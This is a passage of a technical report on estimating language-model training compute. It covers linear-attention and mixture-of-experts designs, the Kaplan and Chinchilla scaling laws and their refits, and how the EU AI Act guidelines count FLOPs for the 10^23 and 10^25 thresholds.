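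The recurrent step has two formulas because it runs differently in generation and training. In generation, the layer processes one token at a time, and each head takes 6p² + 8p + 12 FLOPs when keys and values both have length p. The 6p² exceeds the 4p² of simple linear attention because the layer also scales its state with learned gates. In training, the layer processes the 64 tokens of each chunk in parallel and passes the state to the next chunk. The FLOPs per token then depend on the chunk size but still not on n.

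For heads of length 128, the formulas give about 99,000 FLOPs per token per head in generation and 84,000 in training. By the same conventions, causal attention takes 258.5n FLOPs per token per head in training, where n is the sequence length in tokens. The two designs therefore use the same number of training FLOPs at about 325 tokens, and at 8,192 tokens attention uses 25 times as many.

Beck and colleagues' formula for generating text with a Transformer also contains the causal factor, which they typically set to one half. The factor should be 1 for tokens generated one at a time.

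Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, give a more compact comparison. They write the training FLOPs for each design as the standard parameter term times a factor. For Llama the factor contains n/(6d), the full-counting ratio. For three linear or recurrent designs, a term that depends only on the number of heads replaces it. For their models with 7 billion parameters, which have 32 heads and a width of 4,096, the formulas give these additions at 8,192 tokens:

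| Design | Term in the formula | Addition to the parameter term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | n/(6d) | 33% |
| TNL (linear attention) | 1/(2h) | 1.6% |
| HGRN2 (recurrent) | 1/(3h) | 1.0% |
| cosFormer2 (linear attention) | 3/(4h) | 2.3% |

A fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text. Shen and colleagues ran an easy test in which a question and its answer were hidden in contexts of up to 16K tokens, and found that Llama's success rate stayed at about 50%. The best linear or recurrent design reached 30%, and only in contexts of about 4.8K tokens.

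Developers therefore often mix linear-attention and full-attention layers. The part of the context term that grows with n is then 4L′nd, where L′ is the number of full-attention layers. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear's developers found that three linear-attention layers per full-attention layer worked best at a fixed FLOP budget, and that equal numbers worked nearly as well.

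### Which designs are common in 2026

Mixture-of-experts layers are now the norm in large open-weight models. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common design as many small experts, a fixed number of which process each token, with optional shared experts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Only one of the models in its comparison has fewer active parameters.

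Moonshot AI took the idea further in Kimi K3. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company released the model in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes feed-forward layers with a width of 7,168, two shared experts and 896 routed experts, of which each token uses 16. One projection halves the vector to 3,584 numbers before the routed experts, and another restores the full width afterwards. With these dimensions, a token uses about 718 million of the 29.8 billion feed-forward weights in a layer, or 2.4%. The 16 routed experts and the two projections account for 580 million of those. Without the narrower vectors, the experts alone would use 1,057 million.

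Attention varies more between models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with grouped-query attention over the whole context in all 62 layers, although MiniMax had previously used a hybrid design. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses sliding windows in its first two layers and compressed sparse attention in the other 38.

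Published layer counts for hybrid models need careful reading. The count for Nemotron-H, for example, includes each recurrent, attention and feed-forward module as a separate layer. The 56-billion-parameter version has 54 recurrent layers and 10 attention layers, and only the attention layers contribute a context term that grows with n.

The next table applies 6ND to four mixture-of-experts models with published token counts. It leaves out the context term and all post-training.

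| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, active | 6ND, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.8 billion | 229.9 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

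For all four models, the correct figure is below 10^25 FLOP and the incorrect one is above it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct figure is only 3% below. The model also has a module for predicting tokens further ahead, like the one that added about 4% to DeepSeek-V3's training compute, so including it could put DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training above 10^25 FLOP.

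## How FLOP counts enter scaling laws

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs. It estimates a model's prediction error from its parameter count N and its number of training tokens D. Developers fit the curve to small models and extend it to large ones, which they can usually afford to train only once. Training takes C ≈ 6ND FLOPs, so a developer with a fixed FLOP budget who wants a larger model has to train it on fewer tokens.

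The loss measures a model's prediction error. For each token, it takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it averages these values over all tokens. A loss of 1.94 means that the geometric average of those probabilities is about 14%.

### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their training runs with the formula

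loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. The constants apply to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens, so losses from different studies aren't directly comparable.

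The table applies the formula to Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models with similar training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, the later model, to test their scaling law.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

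Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.031 relative to Chinchilla, but its shorter training raises it by 0.088.

### The best split of a fixed budget

With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), and the formula becomes

loss = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

A larger N shrinks the second term and increases the third. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

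At this point, adding 1% to the parameters would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% to the tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents a and b always add up to 1. If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, and the best model size and number of tokens each grow with the square root of the budget. A model trained at the optimum for its budget is called compute-optimal. The term covers only training compute, not the compute used to run the model afterwards.

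### Kaplan's exponent and Hoffmann's

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best N grows as C^0.73. By that result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5, so model size and token count should each grow by a factor of 3.2. Between the two papers, developers mostly enlarged their models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

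Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent by three methods:

| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Train each model size for four different lengths, then find the run with the lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 |
| Fix nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, train models of several sizes at each, and locate the lowest loss with a parabola | 0.49 |
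| Fit the loss formula to all the runs | 0.46 |

Researchers call the curves in the parabola method IsoFLOP curves, because every run on a curve uses the same number of FLOPs.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two laws directly. For a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, they calculated an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters from their own law and 4.68 billion from Kaplan's. They then trained models of 2.80 and 4.74 billion parameters with the same depth-to-width ratio, batch size and maximum learning rate. By the 6ND estimate, the smaller model was trained on about 60 billion tokens and the larger one on about 35 billion. The smaller model reached a lower final loss.

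Porian and colleagues quote Kaplan's law as N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C/(8.64 × 10^19))^0.73, which gives 7.8 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOPs, or 4.68 billion if C is halved. Hoffmann and colleagues probably halved C because in Kaplan's law it is the minimum compute needed with very small batches, and training at the batch size that Kaplan's paper recommends takes about twice as much.

At 10^21 FLOPs, the choice between the two laws matters little. A later refit of the loss formula, discussed below, predicts that the two models' losses differ by only 0.009, which the larger model could make up with about 9% more compute. The laws diverge as compute budgets grow. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, Kaplan's law with the same halving gives about 485 billion parameters, while Hoffmann's first method gives 67 billion.

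Hoffmann and colleagues tested the law at that larger budget by training Chinchilla. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This comparison is less controlled than the one at 10^21 FLOPs, because the researchers also changed the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and stored a more precise copy of the weights. In their tests on smaller models, these changes alone lowered the loss.

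### How much of the gap is bookkeeping?

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of the disagreement between the two laws to the definition of N, the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters and their FLOPs, and they studied models from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the smallest models, nearly all the weights are embeddings.

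Pearce and Song relate total parameters to the parameters outside the embeddings, here called M, by

N = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3).

The cube root appears because, if width and layer count grow together, M grows with the cube of the width, but the embedding matrix grows only in proportion to the width. By this formula, embeddings make up 83% of the total when M is one million, half when M is about ten million, and 4.5% when M is one billion.

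Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count can turn an exponent of 0.5 into one near 0.73. Suppose the best number of tokens, D, grows in proportion to total parameters. In very small models, most parameters are embeddings, so the total and D both grow as M^(1/3), where M is the number of non-embedding parameters. Kaplan's method counts compute as 6MD, which then grows as M^(4/3), so M grows as the 3/4 power of the counted compute.

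Embeddings make up most of the parameters in Kaplan's smallest models but only a small share in the largest, so Pearce and Song simulated the whole range. They used the loss formula to generate training curves for 20 model sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants and 0.78 with refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. These models had a context length of only 16 tokens, so the experiment checks the counting argument but provides little evidence about large models.

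Porian and colleagues took the more expensive route and repeated Kaplan's study. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two datasets of web text. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Setup | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the FLOPs for output scores | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
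| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

Pearce and Song include embedding parameters in the parameter count, and including the FLOPs used to compute the output scores makes the same correction to the compute count. When a model reuses its embedding matrix to compute the output scores, a researcher who leaves that matrix out omits both its parameters and those FLOPs.

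Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate, the size of each weight update, rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For small budgets, the best run would have ended before the warm-up did. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to finish the warm-up, which made data look more important at small budgets and model size more important as budgets grew. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

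The optimiser settings had a similar effect. With Kaplan's batch size of 524,288 tokens, the best small runs had only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose smaller batches for smaller models and adjusted the learning rate and one other optimiser setting to match.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested a different cause, that Kaplan's learning-rate schedule didn't match the length of each run. Correcting the decay lowered the exponent by only 0.03 in this experiment, and the final setup reached an exponent of about 0.5 with a constant learning rate. Decay still lowers the loss, especially in larger runs, but it hardly changes the best model size.

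On these figures, the counting correction closes 38% of the gap on one dataset and 48% on the other, though the shares could differ if the corrections were applied in another order. Pearce and Song attribute more to counting partly because they start from 0.73, which already includes Kaplan's own correction for batch size. The uncorrected exponent was 0.88. When Porian and colleagues used well-tuned optimiser settings but restored the original FLOP count and warm-up, they got 0.717. So the published difference between 0.73 and 0.50 comes mainly from the missing output-layer FLOPs and the long warm-up.

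### Counting attention

Both explanations rely on 6ND, which leaves out the context term. Porian and colleagues repeated their analysis with N + Lnd in place of N to include causal attention. This raises the FLOP count for their models by 10% to 21%, with no steady trend across model sizes, so the exponents stayed close to the earlier ones.

Even so, the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's budget came out about 16 billion parameters larger, for a model of roughly 70 billion, because the prediction was extrapolated so far. The largest budget at which Porian and colleagues compared model sizes was 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, and Chinchilla's was about 23,000 times as large. Over that range, raising the exponent by 0.02 raises the predicted size by 22%. They couldn't determine which FLOP count predicts the optimum better, though the one without attention came slightly closer to Hoffmann's result.

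Beck and colleagues studied attention at larger scale, using full FLOP counts for 292 runs of Llama-style Transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Their exponent matched the one from Porian and colleagues. They also compared context lengths of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens and found that the best Transformer for a given compute budget gets smaller as the context gets longer. Comparing tokens then takes up more of the budget and leaves less for multiplying by weights. A rule that translates FLOPs into parameters holds only for a particular context length, but most published versions don't state one.

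### Refits and replications

Hoffmann's third method gave an exponent of 0.46, lower than the other two methods, with suspiciously narrow confidence intervals. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's plots and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the published constants biased predictions further. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods.

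Pearce and Song list the corrected constants as E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, along with the original ones before rounding. The next table shows the formula's best N at Gopher's budget for four sets of constants, all from the same family of training runs. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted the last set to 217 runs below 10^21 FLOPs to check their software.

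| Constants | a | Best parameters | Best tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.45 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.46 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Czech and colleagues, least squares | 0.57 | 124 billion | 0.8 trillion | 6 |

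Rounding two exponents to two digits shrinks the recommended model by a fifth. The corrected fit comes very close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The last row shows how much the recommendation can change when a fit includes only small runs. The corrected constants are the better choice for recommendations at this scale because they agree with Hoffmann's other methods.

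Czech and colleagues mainly examined the parabola method, which Meta used to plan Llama 3. The method fits a symmetric parabola to a loss curve that is lopsided unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off the true optimum. The error grows if the tested model sizes aren't centred on that optimum. Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 data off Meta's published chart and fitted the loss formula to it directly. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the parabola method gives a token count about 60% higher than that direct fit.

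The better split would have reached the same loss with only 6.5% less compute, so the waste is smaller than this suggests. Czech and colleagues estimate the saving at $1.4 million. It is still about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, or eight times the training compute of GPT-3. The 6.5% estimate assumes that the loss formula is correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who had found the mismatched parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper, tested how much such discrepancies change the conclusions. They found that the advice on compute-optimal training still holds.

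More recently, researchers have questioned the formula more than the exponent. Beck and colleagues got a better fit by raising the sum of the two penalty terms to a further power. This changes the predicted loss but not the derivation of the best N, because whatever minimises the sum also minimises a power of it. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's separate exponents with a link between model size and data like the one in Kaplan's formula. On Farseer, a large set of runs, the combined formula had about a third of the error of Hoffmann's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half when extrapolating to more data. The two formulas' errors were nearly equal for the most distant predictions.

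Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, split the model-size term into width and layer count:

loss = E + c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/d + c₃/L.

They argue that general properties of Transformers determine these exponents, while the data and the details of the architecture determine the coefficients. Since N ≈ 12Ld², the best shape for a given N has a constant ratio of width to layer count, and the model-size term of the loss then falls as N^(1/3). With equal exponents for N and D, the best N grows as C^0.5. For the Chinchilla runs, they estimate a best ratio of about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180, a range that includes GPT-3's 128, adds less than 5% to the part of the loss above E.

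Even if the paper is right about the exponents, the number of tokens per parameter wouldn't be universal. In its formula, that number is the cube of a ratio between two coefficients, so a 10% increase in the ratio raises the number by about a third. The paper presents the theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and its data from the Pythia models cover only a limited range of widths and depths.

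### From a budget to a model

Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and many people use that number as a rule of thumb. With D = 20N, the 6ND rule becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²,

so N = √(C/120). The table applies this to the three budgets that appear in laws and proposals, and compares it with two sets of fitted constants.

| Budget, FLOPs | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Tokens | Parameters, constants from Besiroglu and colleagues | Parameters, unrounded constants from Hoffmann and colleagues |
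|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 29 billion | 18 billion |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 312 billion | 148 billion |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 1,016 billion | 424 billion |

A hundredfold increase in the compute budget makes the model only ten times as large under the 20-token rule. Projecting to 10^26 FLOPs means going about 33,000 times beyond the highest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their results that would make the best models at large budgets smaller than a straight-line projection suggests.

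Anyone who takes such figures from Hoffmann's paper should check them against 6ND. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the main text gives a budget of 4.41 × 10^24 FLOPs, but the table beside it gives 3.85 × 10^24. In the appendix, the third method's budget for the same size has a misprinted exponent. The printed budget is below 10^25 FLOPs, but the 12 trillion tokens listed next to it imply 1.26 × 10^25.

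The loss changes slowly around the optimum. Under the corrected constants, training a model with half or twice the optimal number of parameters wastes about 16% of the compute. Developers therefore lose little by training a somewhat smaller model for longer, and they save compute every time someone uses it. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter. The 20-token rule would give 563 billion parameters for the same budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs.

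Models can also reach a budget with a much less balanced mix of parameters and training tokens. The next table gives the token count at which models of different sizes reach each budget, with compute calculated as 6ND.

| Parameters | 10^23 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs | 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16.7 trillion | 1,667 trillion | 16,667 trillion |
| 8 billion | 2.1 trillion | 208 trillion | 2,083 trillion |
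| 70 billion | 0.24 trillion | 23.8 trillion | 238 trillion |
| 405 billion | 0.04 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Training a model with one billion parameters using 10^23 FLOPs would take about 17 trillion tokens, more than Llama 3 405B processed in pre-training. By the corrected constants, its loss would be about 2.20, compared with 2.03 for the best model trained with the same compute. A compute-optimal model of about 5 billion parameters could reach 2.20 with 3.7 × 10^21 FLOPs, a 27th of the compute. This example applies the formula at nearly 17,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the 2,200 that Beck and colleagues tested, so the factor of 27 is only a rough estimate.

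The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter is a poor guide to the size of mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOPs to pre-train. The rule gives 284 billion parameters for that compute, but the model has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active, and it trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter.

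## How European Union law tells developers to count

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act contains one FLOP threshold, 10^25, above which stricter rules apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add another, 10^23, to help developers determine whether a model is general-purpose. An annex to the guidelines explains how to estimate training compute for both thresholds. Although they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

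### Duties above 10^23 and 10^25 FLOPs

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOPs, and an unusually capable model can be general-purpose with fewer than 10^23.

The Act gives no FLOP figure for this. One of its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission turned that description into a FLOP count by looking at eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. Its draft proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after dropping several example models that universities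 and non-profits had trained only for research.

A model with one billion parameters must train on 16.7 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOPs, whereas the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 20 billion tokens for a model of that size. The threshold therefore fits small commercial models, which developers train far past the compute-optimal point.

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the duties from the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

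- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

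A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOPs, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must keep monitoring the total, because later training by the same provider counts toward it. Further reinforcement learning on a released model could therefore take it over the threshold.

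The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the FLOP count, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't help the argument, since the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than showing that it doesn't exist.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026.

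### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If 6ND is used to estimate both amounts of compute, the model's size N cancels out, as the Commission intended. For a model originally trained on D tokens, the threshold is then D/3 tokens.

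| Method of modification | FLOPs per token | Tokens needed to reach a third of 6ND | For Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating all weights | 6N | D/3 | 5.2 trillion |
| LoRA, with the original weights frozen | about 4N | D/2 | 7.8 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning, including rollouts | 8N | D/4 | 3.9 trillion |

The last row assumes that rollouts count as part of the modification. All these figures are far above what ordinary fine-tuning uses. For example, all of OLMo 2's post-training took about half a percent of total compute or less. The European Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

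If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 FLOPs for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. This can be much stricter. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, so a third is 1.1 × 10^24. For a modifier who didn't know that compute and couldn't estimate it, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22, or 33 times lower.

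A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the corresponding duties.

### Two methods and a 30% margin

The annex describes the same two methods as the earlier derivations but uses different notation. Its N and L stand for chips and time, rather than parameters and layers.

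| Quantity | Usual symbol | Symbol in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | N | P |
| Training tokens | D | D |
| Training compute | C | C |
| Number of chips | in words | N |
| Time in seconds | in words | L |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | in words | H |
| Utilisation | in words | U |

If the number of chips changes during training, a provider using the hardware method calculates compute for each period separately and adds the results. The architecture method multiplies the number of full passes (forward plus backward) by the number of operations in each pass. For "some dense large language models", the Commission allows the shortcut C ≈ 6PD, which is 6ND in the usual notation. The factor of 6 implies counting a multiply and an add as two FLOPs.

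The shortcut uses the total number of parameters, so for DeepSeek-V4-Pro it would give a figure 33 times too high. Providers of mixture-of-experts models have to count the operations in a pass instead.

The European Commission illustrates both methods with the eight unnamed models behind the 10^23 threshold. The last column below gives the results recalculated from the annex's inputs.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens or chip time | Figure in the annex | Recalculated |
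|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 A100 hours | 10^23 | 1.08 × 10^23 |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.30 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.66 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.67 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.80 × 10^23 |
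| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.56 × 10^23 |
| H | 1 billion | 370,000 H100 hours | 6.5 × 10^23 | 6.59 × 10^23 |

Model G's developer went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counts every repeat.

The two hardware examples are less convincing because the Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which is higher than Meta reported for Llama 3. At 40%, Model B's total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, below the threshold it helps to justify. Model H's figure is even harder to believe, because by 6ND a model with one billion parameters would have to be trained on about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the table. Either utilisation was far below 50%, or the chip time included work other than training the model's own weights.

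Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. For a model that used 10^25 FLOPs, any estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 meets this standard, so a provider could in good faith report a figure below the threshold for a model slightly above it. Notifications must still give two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. With the full 30% margin, the actual compute behind that figure could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

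The margin covers many ordinary differences between methods. For example, the hardware estimate for Llama 3 405B was 10% to 25% above 6ND. A software setup that repeats every forward pass would exceed the margin, because it raises the hardware estimate by a third.

Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format, so providers can't use weighted measures such as DeepSeek's "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". In the hardware method, they have to use the same peak speed that the utilisation was calculated from. For example, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOPs with causal attention included, which is 39% of what its chips could have done at their 16-bit peak but 19.5% at their 8-bit peak. Combining the 39% with the 8-bit peak would double the estimate.

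### What counts as training compute

The annex defines training compute differently for the two thresholds. For 10^23, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. For 10^25, it is cumulative compute, which as a general rule covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples, and says that the list of exclusions may change as the technology develops:

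| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | yes |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | yes |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | no |
| Evaluating the model or testing it with attacks | no |
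| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | no |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach the new one (distillation) | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | no |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | no |

Recomputation doesn't count, so a provider using the hardware method needs a utilisation figure that excludes it. For the GPT-3-sized model in the Megatron-LM paper, for example, that figure is 34% rather than 45%.

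Synthetic data, which a model writes for use in training, can matter much more. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Suppose the samples are equally long and the generating model has the same N parameters as the one in training. For samples of one token each, the parameter terms are:

- generation: 100 × 2N = 200N FLOPs
- training: 10 × 6N = 60N FLOPs

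Generation makes up 200/260 of the FLOPs, or about 77%. Each token the model trains on takes 26N FLOPs instead of 6N, more than four times as many. If the developer trains on the chosen samples four times, training takes 240N FLOPs and generation's share falls to 45%.

When a larger model generates the training data, generation can account for almost all the compute. Suppose Llama 3 405B generates one trillion tokens and a new model with 8 billion parameters trains on all of them. Generation takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOPs and training takes only 4.8 × 10^22, so the cumulative total is 8.6 × 10^23. The narrower definition appears to cover only training, which would leave the new model below 10^23. Neither count includes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs used to train Llama.

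Publishing synthetic data would also remove the compute used to generate it from the developer's count. The Commission excludes this compute because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That reason makes sense for text collected from the web, but the exclusion as written also covers a developer that generates data, trains on it and publishes it.

Rollouts in reinforcement learning are non-public data that the model generates for its own training, so the compute for generating them belongs in the cumulative count, even if the developer discards some of them. The annex is less clear about using a separate model to score them. It excludes the compute for training the scoring model but doesn't mention the compute for running it. That compute should count under the general rule, since the scores determine how the weights change. In Wilhelm and Kao's example,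 where a 7-billion-parameter model scores the output of a 3-billion-parameter one, scoring accounts for 37% of the total compute.

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the threshold could depend on these rules, since its pre-training compute, estimated as 6ND, is only 3% below 10^25 FLOPs. If post-training added 10%, roughly the share DeepSeek reported for V3.2, the total would be 1.07 × 10^25.

### Footnote 13 and long contexts

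The 6ND shortcut leaves out the context term, so the Commission restricts it to "large" models. Footnote 13 of the guidelines (18 July 2025 version) defines a model as large if its parameter count is "significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context". The stated purpose is to keep the context-dependent compute negligible.

This is almost certainly a mistake, because the condition from Kaplan and colleagues compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's width, not its parameter count. GPT-3's parameter count is about 14 million times its width.

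Nearly every model passes the test as printed. A model with a billion parameters would fail only with a context longer than 12 billion tokens. Even the smallest model Kaplan and colleagues trained, with 768 parameters, would pass at 1,024 tokens, although its context term was more than ten times its parameter term.

Replacing "number of parameters" with "width" would fix the comparison but still leave the word "significantly" to interpret. The 30% margin gives a more definite limit. For a standard layer under causal counting, the context term is n/(12d) of the parameter term, which exceeds 30% when

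n > 3.6d.

Under full counting, the limit is 1.8d. The next table compares the printed test with the 30% limit, using causal counting and each model's own shape.

| Model | Width | Context at which parameters equal n/12 | Context at which attention adds 30% to 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 7.2 billion tokens | 3,100 tokens |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 2.1 trillion tokens | 44,500 tokens |
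| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 4.9 trillion tokens | 58,900 tokens |

Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B matches the annex's Model C in size and token count. It has 28 layers of width 1,024, each with 16 query heads of 128 numbers. The heads' combined length is 2,048, twice the width, so the model reaches the 30% limit at a somewhat shorter context than the 3,686 tokens that 3.6d would give.

Alibaba used sequences of 4,096 tokens for most of the pre-training. At that length, the causal context term per token in a forward pass is

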